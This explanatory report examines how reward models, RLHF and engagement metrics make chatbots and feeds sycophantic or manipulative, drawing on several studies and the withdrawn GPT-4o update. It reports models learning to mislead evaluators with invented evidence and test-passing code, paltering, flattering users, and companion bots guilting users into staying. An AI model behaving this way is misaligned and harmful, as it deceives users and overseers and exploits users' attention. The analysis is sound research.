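Raters first compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number r, called its reward. They fit it so that the difference between two rewards predicts which answer raters will choose:

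$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any difference into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. An answer with a reward 1 higher than the other's wins about 73% of the time, and one with a reward 2 higher wins about 88%.

Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward, while keeping it near its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write this goal as:

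$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here π is the model in training, π_base is the model before this stage, and E[r] is the average reward of π's answers. KL measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_base's. Without the KL penalty, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder towards high rewards. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

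Suppose, to invent a case, that a chatbot can answer a medical question in two ways. One answer is correct and plain, and the other is polished but wrong. Raters miss the error 60% of the time and then prefer the polished answer. The rest of the time they spot it and prefer the correct one. Solving the first equation for the difference in rewards gives the wrong answer an advantage of:

$$r_{\text{wrong}} - r_{\text{right}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

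The table shows how often a model that gave the wrong answer 20% of the time before this stage would do so afterwards. The last column shows the result if raters missed the error only 40% of the time.

| Strength of training (β) | Wrong answers if raters miss the error 60% of the time | Wrong answers if raters miss it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
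| 5 | 66% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

When a modest majority of raters prefer one kind of answer, strong training makes the model give it almost every time, whether or not the majority is right. Careless raters therefore do no harm here as long as they catch the error more often than not. In practice this threshold is less sharp, because a reward model generalises from one prompt to another. If polished answers tend to be accurate on the questions raters can check, the reward model may also learn to reward polish on the questions they can't.

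Shapira and colleagues derive a general version of this result for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user more than the facts or good advice warrant. If p is the share of a model's original answers that agree with a user's false belief, training changes that share by:

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

m₁ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the average among answers that don't, and Z is the average among all answers. Agreement becomes more common only if m₁ is larger than m₀. When training is weak, this just means that agreeing answers earn more reward on average. The factor p(1−p) is close to zero for a model that almost never agreed with the false belief in the first place, so such a model hardly changes. When β is large, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh many mediocre ones.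 A reward model that seems harmless under light training may therefore still cause sycophancy under heavier training.

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the language model, by showing only the best-scoring of several candidate answers, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their persuasion experiments. In the invented case, the wrong answer always has the higher reward, so the user would see it whenever any of 12 candidates was wrong, which would happen 93% of the time.

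In tests with various models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that answers agreeing with false beliefs often earned higher rewards, and that this predicted whether optimisation would make a model more sycophantic. They propose reducing the reward for agreeing answers just enough to stop sycophancy from rising. But users are often right, and a blanket penalty would discourage the model from telling them so. To avoid this, developers would need a reliable way to recognise false beliefs, which is much of the original problem.

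### Experiments on misled raters

A model might learn to exploit quirks of a reward model in ways that would fool no human rater. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They tried two reward models, a general one based on votes from a public website where users compare chatbots, and one based on people's judgments of this task. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then saw the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much if they were correct.

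The researchers also trained a small model to write programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

| Task | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
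| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the model's answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. They didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained.

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more relevant and sometimes included convincing statistics. The trained version also argued consistently, while the untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on whether its answers were correct, its accuracy improved and its mistakes misled people far less often, which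 suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which hardly anyone can read in three minutes. Evaluators had to rely on the model's argument, as a hurried user would, so the results may not apply to raters with plenty of time. In the programming experiment, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This makes it less surprising that the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests.

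In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in a simulated shop. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. In the simulation, an AI assistant helped a shopper who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product didn't, or gave it no information either way.

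Before training on user satisfaction, a small Llama model wrote that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where its information showed otherwise and 20.9% of cases where it had no information. After training, those rates were 67.9% and 84.5%, and more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating.

The training might have confused the model about the facts, or it might have made the model less inclined to report them. To find out, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

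$$BI = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

p is the model's belief in a statement, y is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and r is the correlation between them. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, or systematically reverse them, as a liar's would. An index near 1 means that claims have little to do with beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285, mostly because the model's claims changed, while its beliefs changed much less.

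The model also paltered more after training. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, as when a fund manager mentions strong past returns and leaves out the risks. Each instance of paltering lowered the value of a shopper's choice by 0.49 on the researchers' scale before training and by 0.89 afterwards. These figures are less reliable than those for false claims about a feature, because an AI judge identified the instances and people asked to do the same often disagreed with one another.

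The shop was designed so that honest answers would disappoint. In 2,400 more varied scenarios, training increased each type of misleading language by less than 10%. Both studies also used small, older models. Developers now combine human ratings with questions a computer can mark, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

### Whether raters prefer agreement

If human ratings cause sycophancy in the same way, raters must prefer answers that agree with the user. Researchers at Meta checked this in three public collections of human ratings (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). In a collection from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. In ratings from Chatbot Arena, the website that supplied the data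 for Wen and colleagues' general reward model, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In Community Alignment, which covers five countries, they were 15.8% and 14.3%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, but a weak preference can matter after strong training. Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections. If the answers differed in no other way, this would give the agreeable answer a reward advantage of about 0.36, slightly below the 0.41 in the invented case.

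However, much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right, as raters should. The collections differed most when users were wrong. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 3.4 points in Anthropic's collection and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred correction. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users comparing answers to their own prompts, whereas Community Alignment recruits people to study differences in values. Developers could therefore reduce sycophancy by choosing different raters and changing what they ask them to judge.

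Sycophancy may come from written grading criteria as well as from human raters. Developers also use language models to grade answers against such criteria, and a criterion such as "supportiveness" can reward an answer for avoiding disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values likely to have this effect and trained a small Llama model with them. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised these values than when they played them down. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Badly worded criteria can thus contribute to sycophancy, though the effect was modest even for values selected to produce it.

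### How often chatbots side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 11 models and people endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, ignoring answers that took no clear position. It used 3,027 general requests for advice and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It also used 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

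The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, across the advice requests and the Reddit posts (Stanford University, 2026). This appears to be a difference in percentage points, which would make the gap larger than a 49% relative increase. On the general requests, people endorsed the user in 39% of answers, and The Decoder reports that the models were between 38 and 55 percentage points higher. The average gap was 48 points, so a typical model endorsed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, but that figure is not a comparison with people.

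On the Reddit posts, models endorsed the user in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for people. The human figure was zero by design, because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A typical person would not have scored zero, since individual readers often disagree with a forum's verdict.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related objection in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (July 2026). Meng argues that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they also flatter and avoid disagreement (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026).

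Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on the role people expect a chatbot to play, and that any single human standard is imperfect. They had compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outside opinion, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They accepted that a comparison with friends or relatives might give different results. Their answer seems fair for users who want to know whether they were wrong, but less so for those who mainly want sympathy.

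Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, compare each model with itself, so they don't need a human standard. They first asked seven models to comment on the narrator of a Reddit post, as if the narrator were a third party, then sent the same post as though the user had written it. In the second condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 27.7% of the critical judgments it had made in the first, GPT-5 40.6% and a Llama model 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were much rarer, at 4% or less for these three models, so random variation cannot explain the pattern.

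Models often became more sycophantic when they were told about the user's feelings. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy rose by 17 to 25 percentage points when it was told that the user had recently been in a particular emotional state. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects across the models, which often became evasive instead of openly agreeing. In one example, a juror hid that he knew the defendant and pushed for a conviction. When a model was told that he had been sad lately, it said it was understandable that he might feel some satisfaction.

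Li and colleagues also asked for an evaluation only when the narrator was a third party, so in the other condition models may sometimes have given no verdict because the prompt didn't include a request for one. This difference can't explain the effect of emotional information, because the task was the same with and without it.

### Effects on judgment and relationships

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people to test how sycophancy affects users. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which most people would say they were wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how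 much endorsement changed these ratings, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying warmth of tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants who received endorsement also rated the reply as better, trusted the AI more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Neither a warm tone nor being told that a person had written the reply significantly changed participants' judgments, although they trusted advice more when told it came from a person. Gallegos and colleagues similarly found that AI labels did little to change how persuasive policy messages were. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective.

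These experiments measured what people intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. In the closest test of this, participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read endorsement. In the live chats, the AI was given only one side, so some participants it endorsed may well have been in the right.

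There was also no neutral condition. Participants received either endorsement or criticism, so the differences may come partly from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral reply because people often took it as approval. In a later experiment with 1,099 people, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. One conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else is different from thinking oneself right, but the result suggests that criticism may account for a good part of the earlier effect.

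That experiment supplemented Ibrahim and colleagues' five preregistered studies, with 3,075 people, of how sycophantic AI affects close relationships. In one of the five, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral version of GPT-4o. Those who used the sycophantic version expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18), and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

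In the longest study, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations where they might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group ended up almost as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. The difference from the neutral group was 0.37 points on a 7-point scale (d = 0.19). The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70, d = 0.20), though they spent no less time with other people.

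The effects were small, and the sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the four main outcomes: intellectual humility, feeling understood by other people, and how highly people rated themselves. The lower satisfaction was an exploratory result, so it needs another test. Still, random assignment and a neutral comparison make this study stronger evidence about affirmation itself than the single conversations in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effects would grow or fade.

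Affirmation can also help people. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Some users who were isolated or dealing with trauma sought affirming answers and valued the support. Others complained that a chatbot had praised business ideas they knew were bad, or had fed their health anxiety by supplying whatever figures they asked for. People who post about AI on Reddit are not typical users, and those who felt supported may not have benefited, but these accounts suggest that a colder chatbot might not be better for everyone.

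In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a friendly tone did not change people's judgments, so a chatbot could in principle sympathise with a user's anger and still tell them to apologise. But training may not easily separate warmth from endorsement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### What happens as a chatbot gets to know its user

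Many chatbots now remember past conversations or keep a short profile of the user. Researchers from MIT and Penn State University had 38 people use a chatbot in daily life for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each (Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). They then tested five models with and without this history. The history made four of the five more agreeable when giving personal advice, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. The history led models to mirror a user's political views more closely only when it revealed those views. Users said the models had understood their politics correctly about half the time.

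Bhattacharjee and colleagues found something similar in a larger test with 14 models and invented users. Putting a matching profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, the largest effect they found.

Both teams also found that text about someone else could make models more agreeable. In the MIT study, random text from synthetic conversations did this to some models. In the Meta study, a conversation with a different invented user also increased agreement, but a long analytical text slightly reduced it, so length alone can't explain the effect. Models may become more agreeable when the preceding text resembles a personal conversation, even if it contains nothing true about the current user. Neither study shows how much this changes users' beliefs, but both suggest that single-message tests with no history understate the sycophancy regular users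 encounter.

### Recent changes by developers

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) measured sycophancy in real conversations. Anthropic took a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and used automated classifiers to find those in which people sought personal guidance and to judge whether Claude had been sycophantic. The criteria included whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

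The models Cheng and colleagues tested sided with the user on 51% of the Reddit posts, but those posts all came from people others had judged wrong. Many people who ask Claude for guidance are presumably behaving sensibly and give it little reason to object, so the 9% does not mean that Claude is much less sycophantic than those models.

Anthropic then used training data about personal guidance for two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and also improved in other areas. The two versions may differ in other ways, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy substantially by training against it.

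They may lose some approval by doing so. In the last of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say it understood them best. A company that trains on immediate user reactions may therefore bring sycophancy back, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

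## How feeds and chatbots are optimised for engagement

Companies that train chatbots on users' immediate reactions use a method that social media companies adopted years earlier. Software predicts each person's reactions, shows whatever should get the strongest one, and learns from the result. Chatbot developers can apply this method by generating several replies and choosing the one with the strongest predicted reaction, or by retraining the model to write replies that get stronger reactions.

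Training on raters' judgments is slow because the raters have to read and compare answers. Users' reactions are far more plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect, but users react for many reasons.

### How a feed ranks posts

In 2018, Facebook started ranking posts by a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". Arvind Narayanan reconstructed the formula from public statements and leaked documents in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The software multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction to a post by a weight that the company has chosen, then adds up the results:

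$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\,P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{reply}}\,P(\text{reply}) + w_{\text{share}}\,P(\text{share}) + \dots$$

Facebook also adjusted the score for how close the user was to the person who posted. The table leaves out this adjustment and uses invented probabilities and weights to rank two posts.

| Post | Like | Reply | Share | Score if all weights are 1 | Score if a reply counts 10 and a share 5 |
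|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| An insult aimed at a politician | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.011 | 0.055 |

The photo ranks first when the weights are equal, but the insult ranks first when replies and shares count for more, even though the predictions are the same. Real weights can be more uneven than these. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that code Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

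A company can measure engagement with every post within seconds. It may care more about whether people will still enjoy its app next year, but it can't trace that back to a single post. Platforms funded by advertising also have a direct interest in keeping people on the app, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out.

The measure a platform optimises can have effects that nobody planned. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because misleading thumbnails were widespread. Facebook intended its 2018 formula to favour posts from friends and family, but posts that provoked outrage gained reach instead. Narayanan also notes that engineers build very little psychology into ranking software, which mostly detects patterns in behaviour. A feed can therefore exploit a weakness in its users that nobody at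 the company has noticed.

### When behaviour misstates what people want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can serve its users badly even if its only aim is to benefit them. They give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may love them or may wish the host would take the bowl away, but a host who goes only by how fast the bowl empties will refill it either way.

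Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's wishes as what the user really wants. An item in the feed is worth v to the reflective side on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user ought to leave, but each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, which carries on regardless. If the user visits at all, the average session length T (in items) and the average net benefit S are:

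$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those they consumed after they would rather have stopped. If S would be negative, the user's reflective side keeps them off the platform. The table uses invented values, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Material in the feed | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
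|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's real interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions become 40% longer whether the company makes the feed more interesting or just harder to stop using, so session length can't show which happened. The last row would especially puzzle a company that relied on session length, because engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits.

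Worse material can also make sessions longer. Someone who wants to pair headphones with a phone needs only one clear video, but will watch for longer if the platform offers several poor ones. A chatbot that takes six messages to answer a simple question would look more engaging than one that answers it straight away.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit, but not how often it is. They also prove that maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising benefit when no material is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable. One might also object to counting only what people want on reflection, since people sometimes enjoy things they feel they ought to regret.

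### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users what they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers used Twitter's API, an interface through which outside software can request data, to get the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

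Twitter users wanted the tweets in their ranked feed slightly more than the most recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (by 0.18), and the ranked ones expressed much more anger (by 0.75). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. At least for political tweets, then, the feed that kept people on the site longer showed them tweets they said they wanted less.

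Feeds could instead rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this by re-sorting about 20 tweets per person according to that person's answers, which reduced anger and partisanship. But this mostly removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote, since each person had only about 20 tweets and half of them were selected for engagement.

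What people say can also mislead, because a participant may tell a researcher they want calm political discussion to sound respectable. This is one reason economists usually trust behaviour more. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general, and more likely to be Democrats.

Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap in values on X (formerly Twitter). In late 2024, they asked 715 American users how important values such as caring and tradition were to them, then measured which values their feeds promoted. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30) and negatively with those that the ranking promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

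Replies may explain part of this. People liked and reposted tweets that fitted their values, but their replies showed hardly any such pattern, presumably because they often replied to argue. If the software treats an angry reply as strong evidence of interest, it will show the user more posts that make them angry. The researchers have not tested this explanation causally, and they had few replies to analyse. Their data covered 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, of which only 6.8% were replies, which would be about 65.

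### Chatbots rewarded for longer conversations

Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, applied the same loop to chatbots early on. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe labelling each chatbot message in past conversations by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a message counted as engaging if the user replied. They trained a small model to predict this label, then used it to score several candidate replies and show the user only the highest-scoring one, much as Hackenburg and colleagues later did with their reward model.

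The researchers then compared users who got the selected replies with users who got ordinary ones. The selected replies made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the number of people who kept coming back over the following month by more than 30%. A prediction model trained on 125,000 messages lengthened conversations by about 9%, and one trained on 24 million lengthened them by about 50%, though part of that improvement came from giving the model more of each conversation as input.

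Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer. That is plausible for entertainment, but Kleinberg and colleagues' objection applies fully, since nobody asked the users whether they were glad they had stayed. The higher rate of return is somewhat better evidence that they were glad. The chatbot was a small model fine-tuned on novels, so we can't infer much from the percentages about how much the method would add to a current model.

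### Training on heart reactions

Meta went further and retrained the chatbot itself. Users of its Meta AI assistant can press and hold a message to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as their measure partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would bring people back.

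Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which 10% had one. They then trained a model to predict the probability of a heart from the message and the conversation before it. Its predictions were useful for comparing versions of the chatbot, since across ten earlier versions the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

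They then trained three versions of a large Llama model on a weighted mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, while the weight for predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned real users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
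|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Answers that broke safety rules | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% rise means roughly 280 more per million replies. The 9.7% rise is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may have sent many.

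Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score has no natural zero. If the score works like the rewards in the previous section, a gap of 0.25 means raters would prefer the answer from the version without hearts about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not dramatic loss.

The retrained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The prediction model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because users seldom give hearts to refusals. Training a chatbot on hearts therefore mainly makes it warmer and does little to reward accuracy.

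The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart as a friendly way to end a chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The training raised the number of hearts partly by making the chatbot send the kind of message that had received them before, whether or not the conversation was over.

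The experiment's design may have made this easier. The researchers applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so a needless goodbye in answer to a prompt from the hearts set lost no points for being unhelpful. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. The experiment also can't show what hearts would do as the only reward, because the other two rewards, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model, probably limited the changes.

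### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI caused a similar problem by accident when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

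OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes combined in the update, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the chatbot's memory of past conversations may sometimes have made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

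The update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

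An A/B test of this kind could hardly have caught the problem, because thumbs-up ratings were both part of the training reward and one of the measures in the test. If training makes a model better at earning approval, a test that measures approval will show an improvement, whatever else has changed. The testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when the A/B results look good.

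This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs-up reward is a likely cause, and the Meta results make that more plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much it contributed.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

When a user says goodbye, some chatbots try to stop them from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps that offer artificial friends or partners. On each app, GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying goodbye. Companions on five of the apps replied manipulatively to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness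 app run by a public benefit corporation, and it gave no manipulative replies.

To see whether these replies work, the researchers built a companion and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes, then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

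| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

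Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. Curiosity seems to explain the success of the "one more thing" reply. With the others, people often wrote more because they were angry. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages, and neither did guilt, even when the reply seemed designed to cause it. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people repeated that they were leaving, often politely. A company that counts messages would record all these extra messages as engagement.

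The "one more thing" figure is a little less striking than it looks, because the reply almost forces people to ask "what is it?", while a neutral farewell gives them nothing to answer. But people also minded this reply least. They were no more inclined to leave an app that used it than one that said a plain goodbye, so a company that watched for complaints and cancellations might never find a reason to stop using it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

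These are effects on a single conversation. In three sets of real chats, users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations, though more often in long ones.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know where the manipulative replies come from. Developers may have written instructions that encourage them, or the replies may have emerged from training. Chai's 2023 method shows how training could produce them. If a message counts as a success only when the user answers it, training favours cliffhangers over graceful farewells. Meta's use of hearts had the opposite effect, leading to goodbyes that nobody had asked for. Yet of the five apps that gave manipulative replies, Chai gave them least often, so its reward can't be the whole explanation, though the company may have changed its method by the time of the test. A model fine-tuned on fiction might also produce clingy characters without any reward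 for keeping people talking.

### What companies say and what outsiders can check

Chai's researchers openly set out to lengthen conversations, but OpenAI rejects that aim. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says that it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such breaks help most when the material is hard to put down and make little difference otherwise.

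OpenAI also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which is another form of engagement. Return visits are probably a better guide to whether users benefit than session length is. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to visit, so people come back only if they expect to benefit. But they return as readily for a tiny benefit as for a large one, so the user in the invented example would still return after their benefit had fallen from 5 to 1. Real people also open apps out of habit, which the model leaves out.

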